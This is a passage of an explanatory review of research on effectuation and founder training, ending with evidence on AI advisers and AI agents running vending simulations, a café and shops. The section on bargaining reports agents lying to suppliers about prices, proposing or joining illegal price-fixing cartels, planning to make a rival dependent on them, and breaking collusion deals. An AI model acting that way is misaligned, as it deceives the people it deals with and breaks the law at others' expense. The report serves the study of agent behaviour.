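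This result is attractive because investors usually expect to give up some large successes if they avoid risk. Suppose an investor who relies on prediction backs ten companies and has one great success, three moderate successes and six failures. An investor who emphasises control might have one great success, five moderate successes and four failures.

The study also has an advantage over founder surveys, since a failed company does not remove its investor from the sample. But investors who lost so much that they gave up would still be missing. The investors also answered the questions after making their investments, so the results may have shaped their answers. An investor whose companies have mostly survived may come to believe that she can control what happens to them, and one with many failures may decide to analyse the next market more carefully. Perry and colleagues add that the study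 covered only control, not the other parts of effectuation.

### What these studies can establish

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who chose their own approach and then described both the approach and the result. The two could therefore be correlated for several reasons even if effectuation had no effect on results.

#### Founders describe themselves

The same person often reports both how a venture is run and how well it performs. A cheerful founder may rate both her flexibility and her sales relative to competitors higher than a gloomy founder with the same business would. If this tendency accounted for 15% of the variation in each measure, it would produce a correlation of 0.15 between them even if they were otherwise unrelated.

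Smolka and colleagues tested for this problem by looking for a single factor behind all the answers. The largest factor explained 33% of the variation, which reassured them because it was less than half. But a much smaller bias could explain a coefficient of 0.12, and they accept that the test cannot rule out such a bias. Yang and colleagues got similar results using a second person's answers where they had them, but that was at only about 50 firms.

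Founders also have to remember what they did, and the student founders' ventures were five years old on average. A founder whose business has succeeded may remember a lucky change of direction as flexibility, or a vague intention as a plan.

#### Closed ventures are missing

A survey of operating firms can make effectuation look better than it is, even if the founders answer accurately. Suppose 100 effectual founders and 100 causal founders each start a venture, and in both groups 20 ventures are strong and 80 are weak. The effectual founders stop when they reach their affordable loss, so 60 of their weak ventures have closed by the time of the survey. The causal founders have raised more money, so only 30 of their weak ventures have closed. Among the ventures still operating, 20 of the 40 effectual ones are strong, compared with 20 of the 70 causal ones.

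The researcher finds 40 effectual ventures, 50% of them strong, and 70 causal ones, 29% of them strong. She concludes that effectual ventures perform better, even though both groups had the same chance of building a strong one. The bias can also run the other way. If some effectual founders give up on ventures that would have become strong with more money, she will not see those losses either.

#### Success can change how founders reason

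Good performance may also make founders more or less effectual. A successful firm finds it easier to get commitments from customers and can afford to experiment, but it may also have to plan more as it grows. Perry and colleagues describe Harting's case study of CarMax, a used-car retailer that grew out of the electronics chain Circuit City. Effectual reasoning accounted for over 60% of the coded passages about the first phase of CarMax's development and became less common later. If firms often change this way, a survey of current practice will tend to link planning with success, even where the founders planned little at the start.

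Smolka and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking how the founders had begun, but they asked only once and accept that they can't infer causes from the answers. Following founders from their first decisions would show the order of events, but those who choose an effectual approach may still differ from the rest in experience, contacts or the kind of market they enter. To make the groups comparable, researchers have to assign the approach at random.

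The surveys are more useful for rejecting extreme claims. If effectuation were the main reason ventures succeed, its relationship with performance should be much stronger than 0.12, unless the questionnaires measure it very badly. Planning also seems unlikely to be useless in new ventures, since founders who report planning consistently report doing at least as well as others.

Some studies also support the theory's claim that the best approach depends on the situation. Smolka and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Brettel and colleagues of research and development projects inside companies. Effectual reasoning was associated with better results in highly innovative projects, and causal reasoning with better results in less innovative ones. This does not prove causation either, but general optimism among managers would not easily explain the reversal.

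### Is effectuation a good theory?

Better data would not help much without predictions to test, and Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015) argue in *Effectuation as Ineffectual?* that the theory often does not provide them. They judged effectuation on how well it builds on observation and earlier research, how well it explains events, and whether researchers and practitioners can test and use it. They found that it met only some of these criteria.

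Arend and colleagues' most useful objection is that the theory names the things that matter, such as means, partners and surprises, but often does not say in which direction a change in one affects another. More means might help a founder because she can do more with them, or hurt her because she no longer has to be inventive. The theory allows both, so neither result could disprove it. They also complain that it is unclear which result effectuation should improve. It could be the creation of something new, the losses from failure or the founder's personal success.

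They also think the theory leaves out why customers would want the product. A founder can start from her means, limit her losses and find willing partners, and still make something that costs more to produce than anyone will pay. The theory also doesn't explain how she would keep imitators away once the product succeeds. Commitments partly answer the first objection, because a customer who pays in advance has shown that he values the product, but they do little to keep imitators away.

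Another, less convincing objection is that effectuation is true by definition. On this view, anyone with few resources in an unpredictable market would have to protect what they have, look for help, gather information and remain flexible, so the theory merely describes the only sensible response. But a founder in that position could also borrow as much as possible and bet on one vision, and some do. Sarasvathy's comparisons with students and executives also show that people given the same imaginary product respond very differently. Arend and colleagues themselves call some of the advice counterintuitive and even dangerous, for example because lenders usually want to see a plan, which contradicts the claim that it is the only sensible response.

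Their point about originality is stronger. Other scholars had already written about improvisation, learning from cheap experiments and bricolage, which means making do with whatever is at hand. Sarasvathy arguably contributed by combining such ideas into one method and contrasting it with prediction. But if effectuation is a combination of existing ideas, it is harder to credit the whole method when only one part, such as flexibility, correlates with better performance.

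#### The replies

Read, Sarasvathy, Dew and Wiltbank defended effectuation as a pragmatist theory in one of several replies that the *Academy of Management Review* published in 2016. They accepted that researchers need to explain in more detail how founders can usefully mix predictive and non-predictive strategies.

Gupta, Chiles and McMullen argued for judging effectuation as a process theory, which explains how events unfold over time, whereas Arend and colleagues mostly asked how one variable changes another. Garud and Gehman discussed performativity, the idea that a theory can change the practice it describes. Business schools teach effectuation, so if their graduates start behaving as the theory describes, their behaviour is not independent evidence that founders naturally reason that way.

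Arend and colleagues answered that effectuation was neither pragmatist nor process theorising and remained "ineffectual". The defenders are right that a process theory doesn't have to predict how much each extra partner adds to profits. A history of how Netscape or the tag standard came about can be informative without that prediction. But pragmatists still have to say in advance what would count as helping founders.

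### Testing a claim that the theory does not make

Sarasvathy has said that acting effectually does not by itself make a venture succeed. In her 2001 paper, she likewise said she was not presenting effectual processes as "better" or "more efficient" than causal ones. Many researchers have nonetheless tested whether effectual ventures perform better.

Sarasvathy and her colleagues are partly responsible for this. Perry and colleagues note that in 2005 she and Read proposed testable links between effectual reasoning and new ventures' performance. Read then led the first meta-analysis, and Sarasvathy co-wrote the study of angel investors, which reported fewer failures, not just cheaper ones. That result is hard to reconcile with her statement that each venture's chance of success stays the same, unless investors can use control in ways that founders cannot.

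The founder surveys are easier to reconcile with her statement, because she was referring to the chance that a venture succeeds, while the surveys compare ventures that have already survived. Effectual reasoning could help a surviving firm sell more without making survival more likely. The higher ratings could also arise because founders who reason this way close weak ventures early and cheaply, as in the example of the 200 founders. In that case, the ratings would be higher because the weak ventures were missing from the surveys, not because the remaining ones performed better.

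A study can also miss the benefit she does claim. Suppose 20 of 100 effectual founders and 20 of 100 causal founders succeed equally well, but each failure costs an effectual founder $20,000 and a causal founder $100,000. The effectual group's 80 failures cost $1.6 million, and the causal group's 80 failures cost $8 million. A researcher who surveyed only the successful ventures would find no difference between the groups and might conclude that effectuation is useless, although it had saved the founders $6.4 million.

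This may be why affordable loss does badly in the surveys. Smolka and colleagues suggest that the rule is useful for avoiding losses, not for raising performance. Founders who invest less may well have smaller sales and profits while the business is running, and they benefit from the rule mainly if the business closes. The explanation is plausible, but it needs evidence from closed ventures, including how much their founders lost and whether they started again.

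## What do randomised trials say about planning, testing and acting first?

Random assignment removes the main weakness of the surveys, in which founders chose their own way of working. At least two randomised trials have taught effectuation to some founders and other methods to the rest. Both found that effectuation training made founders less likely to close their ventures, but their results differ on whether it raised revenue. Researchers have run more trials of the main rival advice, which is to state assumptions as hypotheses and test them.

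### Training founders in effectuation

Messinese (2022), in *Essays on predictive and non-predictive strategies*, a doctoral thesis, randomly divided 308 early-stage Italian start-ups into three groups. All of them received 24 hours of online training between October 2020 and February 2021, and about 70% of the material was the same. Every founder learned to interview customers, run simple tests and fill in a business model canvas, a one-page chart of a firm's customers, partners, costs and income. The remaining 30% differed:

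- *Effectual group (105 start-ups).* Founders learned to set an affordable loss, seek advance commitments and make use of surprises. When somebody gave them feedback, they considered whether that person might join the venture.
- *Scientific group (102).* Founders wrote down a theory of why their idea should work, derived hypotheses from it and decided in advance what test result would count as a pass.
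- *Control group (101).* Founders used the shared tools however they liked.

The founders of two of the ventures responded very differently to bad news. Talia was to be an online marketplace for sustainable Italian fashion. Its founder, who worked scientifically, expected young women to distrust big retailers' claims about sustainability and small brands to want a new sales channel. Her tests contradicted both expectations, and she dropped the idea. The founder of Kora, who worked effectually, wanted to sell made-to-measure swimwear. She set a limit on the money and time she could lose, persuaded an aunt to sew the first pieces and got an influencer to join the venture. She failed to sell the collection, and potential customers criticised it harshly, but she was still within her limit, so she kept going and launched the business.

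By December 2021, 89 of the 308 start-ups (29%) had closed. The table shows the differences between the groups after Messinese adjusted for their instructors.

| Comparison | Difference in share closed | Difference in average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Effectual and control | 4.8 points lower | €159 lower |
| Effectual and scientific | 9.2 points lower | €3,544 lower |
| Scientific and control | 3.3 points higher | €3,673 higher |

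These differences are much less certain than the thesis suggests. Messinese calculated his margins of error by grouping founders by instructor and type of training. With only four instructors, each comparison has eight groups, and the method can badly understate uncertainty with so few. If we treat each start-up as independent instead, the 95% range for the first result runs from a closure rate about 17 points lower to one 8 points higher. The range for the gap between the effectual and scientific groups also includes zero.

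The revenue results are also uncertain. Most of the start-ups earned nothing, and the average was €2,893. A similar rough calculation suggests that effectual training could have lowered revenue by as much as €4,000 or raised it by as much as €3,700, compared with the control group. So the trial did not show that the training had no effect on revenue. The thesis also gives two different *p*-values for the scientific group's advantage over the control group, 0.043 and 0.012.

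Even if the difference in closures is real, it may only mean that founders followed instructions, because the instructors encouraged the effectual group to keep exploring after bad news as long as they could afford it. That advice is only part of the theory. The effectual cycle would also have let Kora's critics change the swimwear in return for a commitment, and a founder who could get no commitments would have had a reason to make something else.

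Nandkumar, Sirigiri and Srikanth, in *Training and Entrepreneurial Decision-Making Revisited*, ran a larger trial with 658 early-stage start-ups. They compared training in effectuation, the scientific approach and heuristics (rules of thumb), and included a pure control group, which normally means founders who get no training. All three kinds of training raised revenue and made start-ups less likely to close, with moderate effects for effectuation.

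The scientific approach went with more closures in Italy and fewer here. Both results could be right, because the trials used different control groups. Suppose that 40% of untrained founders close their businesses, compared with 30% of those with ordinary training and 35% of those with scientific training. Scientific training would then reduce closures compared with no training, as here, and increase them compared with ordinary training, as in Italy.

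*The Effectiveness of the Effectuation Approach on Opportunity Identification and Pursuit* (2021) describes a third trial, which compared effectuation training with creativity training among 43 owners of small businesses in Uganda. The effectuation course taught owners to start from their available means, while the creativity course encouraged brainstorming and unusual associations. Both groups identified and pursued more opportunities after training, but the increases were larger in the effectuation group. This supports the bird-in-hand principle as a way of getting started, but the trial did not measure how ventures performed and provides little evidence about the quality of the opportunities.

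### Training founders to test hypotheses

The scientific approach that Messinese taught comes from a 2016 trial in Milan. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues describe training 116 Italian start-ups, in two groups, over ten sessions. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which supports trials of business programmes, these were five four-hour lectures and five one-hour meetings with a mentor. Both groups learned how to get feedback from the market, but only one learned to do it as a scientist would. Founders in that group were more likely to make radical changes to what they offered or whom they offered it to.

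Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) then repeated the trial three times and combined the results in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*. One founder in the London trial, who sold consumer electronics, theorised that customers do not care about technical details and only want to solve a particular problem. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and the rest as ordinary products. The cards advertised for specific devices sold much better, and he reported that memory cards had grown to a third of his business.

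The table shows how the scientific training changed the share of ventures that closed and their average revenue.

| Trial | Firms | Effect on share closed | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | +€6,999 |

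The effect on closing is the most reliable result in this research. It has the same direction in every trial, and in the combined sample it is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on changing course is more complicated than the first trial suggested. Scientific training did not clearly change the total number of radical changes, but it made founders 8.3 points more likely to change course exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to do so more than twice. Camuffo and colleagues think a theory helps founders see which change is worth making, so they need fewer attempts.

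The effect on revenue is less certain because a few firms earned most of the money. One made nearly €1.5 million, which alone adds about €3,900 to the average of whichever group it was in. That is more than half of the €6,999 difference.

The training also changed behaviour only slightly. Research assistants rated how scientifically each founder reasoned on a scale from 0 to 5, and the trained founders scored 0.32 points higher. A course that persuaded more founders might have larger effects, good or bad.

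None of these four trials compared the scientific approach with effectuation. The 2020 paper lists effectuation, along with trial and error, among the habits founders usually rely on. The control groups were free to reason effectually, but nobody taught them how. Founders who do better with scientific training than without it might have done even better with effectual training.

#### Theory, evidence and timing

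Scientific training teaches entrepreneurs to develop a theory and collect evidence. *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that separated the two skills among Tanzanian agribusiness entrepreneurs. One group learned to collect evidence, and the other learned to develop a theory first and then collect evidence. The second group performed better. This is evidence against testing ideas at random, but not directly against effectuation, which narrows down the possibilities through other people's commitments rather than tests.

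The benefit may also depend on how far a venture has developed. Novelli and Spina (2021), in *When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?*, found that more developed British firms did better with scientific training than without it, while less developed ones did worse in the short run. The training led the more developed firms to refine their existing strategies and the others to reconsider the basis of theirs. Leaderonomics' *Rapid or Right?* reports 261 firms, the same number as in the London trial, so the study is almost certainly a closer look at the same firms rather than separate evidence. The result fits Sarasvathy's view that prediction is least useful to founders at the beginning. But the trial did not include effectual training, which might have slowed these young firms down too.

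### When is closing a venture a good result?

Camuffo and colleagues count closing as a benefit, because founders who abandon a bad idea can spend their time and money on something better. This is true only if founders can tell which ideas are bad. Suppose 20 of 100 ventures would each earn €100,000 if they continued, and the other 80 would each lose €10,000. If training leads founders to close ten of the bad ventures, it saves €100,000. If it leads them to close ten at random, they will on average close eight bad ones and two good ones, which saves €80,000 but gives up €200,000 in earnings.

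Camuffo and colleagues included closed ventures in their revenue averages, which gives a partial check on whether scientific founders closed many good ones. If they had, we would expect their group to have earned less, but it seems to have earned more. However, a year or so is too short to show what an abandoned venture might have become.

Nandkumar and colleagues examined founders' mistakes directly, separating errors of omission, such as giving up a good idea, from errors of commission, such as pursuing a bad one. Founders with scientific training had higher revenue but made more errors of judgement, and those who learned heuristics made the fewest. Researchers therefore can't assume that scientific founders close ventures because they judge them better, or that Messinese's effectual group closed ventures less often because they judged them worse.

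### One idea, tested and negotiated

Most founders know hypothesis testing through lean startup, which Eric Ries set out in his 2011 book The Lean Startup, building on Steve Blank's work on finding customers. After spending months on a product that people did not want, Ries concluded that founders should break a business plan into guesses about customers and test each one cheaply. Sarasvathy agrees that business plans do not work, but she thinks lean startup still takes the market as given. Effectual founders try to change the market with the help of people who commit something to the venture.

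Suppose a founder wants to replace disposable takeaway boxes with steel ones, which she would collect and wash. She works out that the service can cover its costs if 15% of takeaway customers pay 50 cents extra for a steel box.

If she follows lean startup, she borrows some boxes and offers them to 200 customers at a lunch counter. Thirty or more buyers, or 15%, would be a good reason to go on, but only 12 people pay. If 15% of all customers were willing to pay, a test like this would find 12 or fewer buyers less than once in a thousand tries, so she should stop, or change the price or the type of customer and test again.

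If she reasons effectually, she also talks to the owner of the counter. He doesn't want her boxes, but he is tired of buying disposable trays for his catering orders. He offers her €1,000 in advance to supply and wash steel trays, and lets her use his dishwasher. The trays cost €900, so she risks little except her time. She now has a reason to go on, even though the boxes failed and she doesn't know how many other caterers would want trays. If nobody had offered anything, she would have looked for another use for her means, even if many people had said in a survey that they liked steel boxes.

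Lean startup and effectuation overlap, since 30 paying customers are both a successful test and 30 small commitments. But they treat the caterer's offer differently. In lean startup, it suggests a new hypothesis, and the founder next finds out how many caterers have the same problem. In effectuation, the caterer's money is enough to justify the next step.

The test in this example took demand as given. It correctly measured demand under the existing rules, with only 6% of customers paying for a steel box while the counter gave out disposable ones free. But a partner who controls the counter can change those rules. If the owner made steel the default and charged for disposables, most customters might accept it. However, this caterer may be the only one in the city who wants steel trays, in which case a test would have shown the founder that she would be washing trays for a single customer.

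Paul Graham's two ventures show the weaknesses of both testing and acting first. A careful test would have saved him a long time trying to persuade art galleries to go online. But Sarasvathy points out that a test would also have rejected his software for online shops, and he was ready when merchants changed their minds. Neither method would have shown him at the time which idea deserved patience, though it is easy to see in hindsight.

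### Personal-initiative training in Togo

The best-known evidence for training people to act comes from a trial of a different programme, personal-initiative training. This psychology-based course teaches people to start things without being told, look ahead and persist when they meet obstacles. Campos and colleagues (2017) randomly divided 1,500 owners of small businesses in Togo into three equal groups. One group took this course, another received conventional business training in subjects such as accounting and marketing, and the third received no training. Over about two years, average profits in the personal-initiative group were 30% higher than in the untrained group. Profits in the conventional-training group were 11% higher than in the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance.

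Personal-initiative training partly resembles effectuation. Owners learned to act on their own ideas without waiting for an opportunity, and to treat setbacks as problems they could work on. But the course also taught them to set goals, plan and anticipate problems, which is closer to causal reasoning. It did not centre on affordable loss or on commitments that let partners reshape the business. Sarasvathy places the training between the adaptive and visionary strategies, not with the effectual one.

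The owners also already had businesses and customers, so the trial does not show how people should create a new market. It is good evidence that teaching people to take the initiative can raise profits more than teaching them standard business practices. It cannot show which part of the course raised profits, and that part may have been the planning.

### Do business plans help?

The evidence on written business plans is observational, meaning that founders chose whether to write one. Delmar and Shane (2003) followed 223 new Swedish ventures and, as Sarasvathy reports, found that founders with plans were less likely to disband their ventures and quicker to develop products and organise the business. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa linked planning with better performance in small firms, but the link was weaker in new firms than in established ones. Honig and Karlsson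 (2004) found no strong link between plans and performance, and concluded that many founders write plans because institutions expect them to or because other founders do.

Founders who write plans may do better for reasons unrelated to the plan. They may be more committed, or their idea may be easier to describe because the market already exists. A later meta-analysis, co-written by Sarasvathy's co-authors Dew and Read, found that people with more education and general work experience plan more, while people with more experience starting ventures plan less. Education could therefore make planning look more useful than it is, and founding experience could make it look less useful.

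The interpretation of Delmar and Shane's main result also depends on whether closing a venture is a bad outcome. They treat a lower rate of disbanding as a benefit of planning, while Camuffo and colleagues treat a higher rate of closing as a benefit of testing. Either could be right about their own founders, but the rate alone can't show whether they are.

### What would a fair trial of effectuation compare?

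A fair trial would test Sarasvathy's claims that effectuation leads to smaller losses from failure, more original successes and better odds over several ventures. Researchers would follow the founders for perhaps ten years, through every venture they start. They would record the money and time lost by both founders and their partners, since a founder can keep her own losses small by passing them on. Judges who did not know which training a founder had received could rate how new each product was.

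The trial would need four groups: effectual training, scientific training, ordinary business training of the same length, and no training. Comparing the effectual and ordinary training groups would show whether effectuation helps founders more than a teacher's attention and a few useful tools do. Comparing each trained group with the untrained one would show whether any of the courses is better than no training.

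Founders would also have to join the trial before choosing a product. The people Messinese recruited already had a business idea, so before the training began they had made one of the most important effectual decisions, which is what to do with their means. Because the theory is meant for unpredictable markets, researchers would have to classify each founder's market as predictable or unpredictable in advance. If effectual training helped just as much in predictable markets, it might still be good training, but the result would count against Sarasvathy's explanation of why it works.

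Such a trial would be expensive. Researchers would need about 1,250 founders in each group, compared with about 100 in Messinese's trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the closure rate from 30% to 25%. They would also need many more than four instructors, so that one gifted teacher could not account for the result. They would need to check that the training changed how founders reasoned, for example by recording them thinking aloud as Sarasvathy did.

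Innovation Growth Lab's *Accelerating the development of entrepreneurial enterprise* describes a funded plan for a series of trials to find out which teaching methods get novices to practise the principles of effectuation. The results would help design training, but a founder deciding whether to follow the principles needs to know how people who follow them fare.

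## How well does AI do when it advises founders or runs a business?

Founders can ask a language model for advice, but in a randomised trial in Kenya, such advice did not clearly change small businesses' average revenue or profits. Language models can also run a business as AI agents, which use tools such as email and a bank card and choose each step without asking a person. The best agents now turn $500 into about $15,000 in a simulated vending business, but two real shops that agents began running in 2026 were still losing money months later.

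### Advice for owners in Kenya and Morocco

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, in trades such as food, farming and car washing. In a trial from May to November 2023, they gave a randomly chosen half of the owners a WhatsApp adviser that ran on the language model GPT-4. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool.

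The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect. In their working paper, Otis and colleagues found that the AI adviser improved results by just over 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial, but worsened them by about 8% for those whose businesses had been doing badly. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be a gain of about 3.5%, which is probably too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of 640 businesses.

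The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. Suppose the adviser tells a caterer to lower her prices and find a cheaper supplier. If she only lowers her prices, she may sell more lunches and still earn less. A language model can produce many sensible suggestions at almost no cost, but the owner still has to predict what each would do in her business.

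GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial does not show how owners would do with a current model. Better advice might help the weaker owners, but perhaps not much if they struggle to choose between suggestions. Like the owners in the Togo trial, these owners already had businesses and customers, so the trial did not test AI as an adviser to founders who are still deciding what to sell.

A small interview study is closer to effectuation. El Guili (2025), in *Dancing with AI*, interviewed twelve Moroccan entrepreneurs who were expanding abroad in farming, traditional crafts and sports technology. The entrepreneurs used generative AI for analysis, partly to keep their experiments affordable, but they themselves made the decisions that depended on trust. When their supply chains broke down, they dropped the AI tools and turned to people they knew.

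El Guili's twelve interviews suggest how founders might combine AI with effectual reasoning, but they can't show how common the combination is. Even if El Guili had picked the founders at random and all twelve had described the same habit, up to 22% of similar founders could plausibly lack it (the upper end of a 95% range). The study also didn't test whether founders who worked this way did better than others.

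### A simulated year with a vending machine

Most of the evidence on agents that run a business alone comes from Andon Labs, a start-up founded in 2023 that tests AI agents. In its *Vending-Bench 2* simulation, an agent receives $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It can search the internet for suppliers, order by email, move stock from a storeroom to the machine, and keep notes and reminders. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

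The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year. Suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. How much customers buy depends on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week.

The table shows average scores from September 2026. The last column comes from four games in which three of the models ran machines at the same location, as reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

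| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Did not take part |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Did not take part |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Progress has been fast. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, averaged about $8,000, and the older Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. An earlier Grok model finished with $35, having lost most of its starting money. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best model's balance.

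The best models keep using their tools steadily all year and get good prices by bargaining hard or finding better suppliers. These skills are useful, but they are not enough to create a business under Knightian uncertainty. The agent doesn't know at first how price and weather affect sales, but it can learn by trying different prices. Andon Labs has already chosen the goal, the type of business and the location. The agent also doesn't have to decide what it can afford to lose, because it begins with only $500.

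Competition makes the task harder. GPT-6 Sol earned about 27% less against rivals than alone, Grok 4.7 about 25% less and Claude Opus 5.5 about 12% less. Townsend and colleagues would expect this, since each agent's best price depends on what the others charge.

### Bargaining, lying and price-fixing

Some agents obtained better terms by lying. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 for each soda and asked for a discount to $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up, which excludes ordinary mistakes.

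This tactic works in a simulation, but a real supplier might check the claim or refuse to deal with the buyer again. Lying was also unnecessary for a high score, since Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, which has the best score, never lied.

Agents have also tried to change the terms on which they compete. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its competitive games, while Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, another Claude model planned to sell stock to a rival until the rival depended on it, then dictate the rival's prices.

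These attempts to shape the market have little in common with the effectual cycle. The cartels would have raised the price of the same drinks and snacks, and the rival in the last example would have lost control of its own business instead of gaining a say in a new one. Price-fixing is also illegal for real companies in the United States.

The agreements were also weak. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Breaking the promise was easy because GPT-5.6 Sol had handed nothing over when it made it. By contrast, Sarasvathy and Dew's widget customer pays $10,000 before the entrepreneur changes the colour.

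### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. In April 2026, it opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that Mona had a budget of just over $21,000. Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed.

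The agent arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. These are real commitments from outsiders that many first-time founders would find hard to arrange, but they are commitments to an ordinary café. None of the wholesalers or officials had to believe in a new product or help design one.

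The daily work went less well. The agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it also bought too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. When old orders dropped out of that text, the agent lost track of what it had already ordered.

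Ordering bread should suit a manager who relies on control instead of long forecasts. She learns by closing time how much the café has sold, a mistake means a few loaves too many or too few, and she can correct the order the next day, but only if she remembers what she ordered. Better records could therefore help this agent more than a better forecast of demand.

In its first few weeks, the café took in more than $5,700, and less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Much of the spending went on one-time setup costs, so the low balance alone was not a bad sign. But *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the language model's fees equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

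Ten purchases a day at $10 each would bring in $100, about half of what the café seems to have taken daily in its first weeks. Many early visitors were amused by the idea of an AI manager, so some of the first sales may have come from curiosity and been a poor guide to demand for the coffee.

### A shop in San Francisco

That same month, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000, a company credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose what to sell, hired painters and a contractor, and interviewed and hired two employees. Mediafax's *Experiment. Pe o stradă din San Francisco a fost deschis primul magazin condus de inteligența artificială* reports that Luna also applied for and got a loan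 when the budget ran short.

The loan is a commitment from an outsider, but people at Andon Labs supported the agent. The company's founders signed the lease. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that the employees legally work for Andon Labs, whose staff sort out their pay when the agent cancels a shift. A lender or an employee could therefore rely on a company with money and a legal identity, so it is hard to know what the agent could have obtained alone.

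The agent did make forecasts. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that it expected a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. It also estimated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. If it meant sales, the estimate looks too low, because rent alone is about $250 a day and the remaining $250 would have to cover two employees and the stock.

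NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees In California* reports that the shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks and closed for three days because the agent had not scheduled anyone to work. The agent also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Trying to sell them resembles the lemonade principle, but it helps only if the gift shop's customers want to buy them.

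In August, the agent fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had lost track of its own lateness policy and acted only after being reminded of it. The shop's finances had not recovered by September, when a reporter from the news site SFGate visited. In Slashdot's summary of the reporter's account, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the shop had no customers, nothing useful for sale and rapid losses.

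The lease shows that Andon Labs was limiting the losses, because the agent inherited the risk and did not have to choose it. Three years' rent comes to $270,000, nearly three times the agent's budget, so a founder with only $100,000 who followed the affordable-loss rule would probably have rented by the month or borrowed a counter. Andon Labs wants to learn what agents can do, and it gains that knowledge and some publicity even if the shop fails, so its decision to accept the lease fits the rule well.

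Neither business allows a fair comparison between AI and people. Many new cafés and shops lose money under human managers, and Andon Labs did not open a second café with a person in charge. The records show the agents making mistakes that a competent manager would avoid, but they don't show how much of the losses those mistakes caused.

### Anthropic's office shop and staff market

The first of these real businesses, in 2025, was much smaller. In *Project Vend*, a joint experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The customers were real, but Andon Labs' staff restocked it and did the other physical work.

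One episode came close to the effectual cycle, because a customer's request changed what the shop sold. An employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. The agent treated the request as an opportunity, found suppliers and began selling "specialty metal items", which became popular in the office. But it sold the cubes for less than it had paid, so its losses grew with each order. Asking customers to pay the full cost in advance would have prevented the losses.

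Kurfürst (2025), in *AI model Claude řídil vlastní obchůdek*, reports that the agent also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online. Yet it gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers. Unlike an effectual founder, the agent often gave people what they asked for without getting a commitment in return.

Anthropic acknowledges that the shop lost money in its first phase. According to the technology news site The Decoder, newer models, better software and more formal procedures had made it profitable by December 2025, although customers could still manipulate the agent and it still made legal errors. But people had diagnosed the agent's mistakes and changed its tools and rules, so the improvement is not evidence that an agent could rescue its own failing business.

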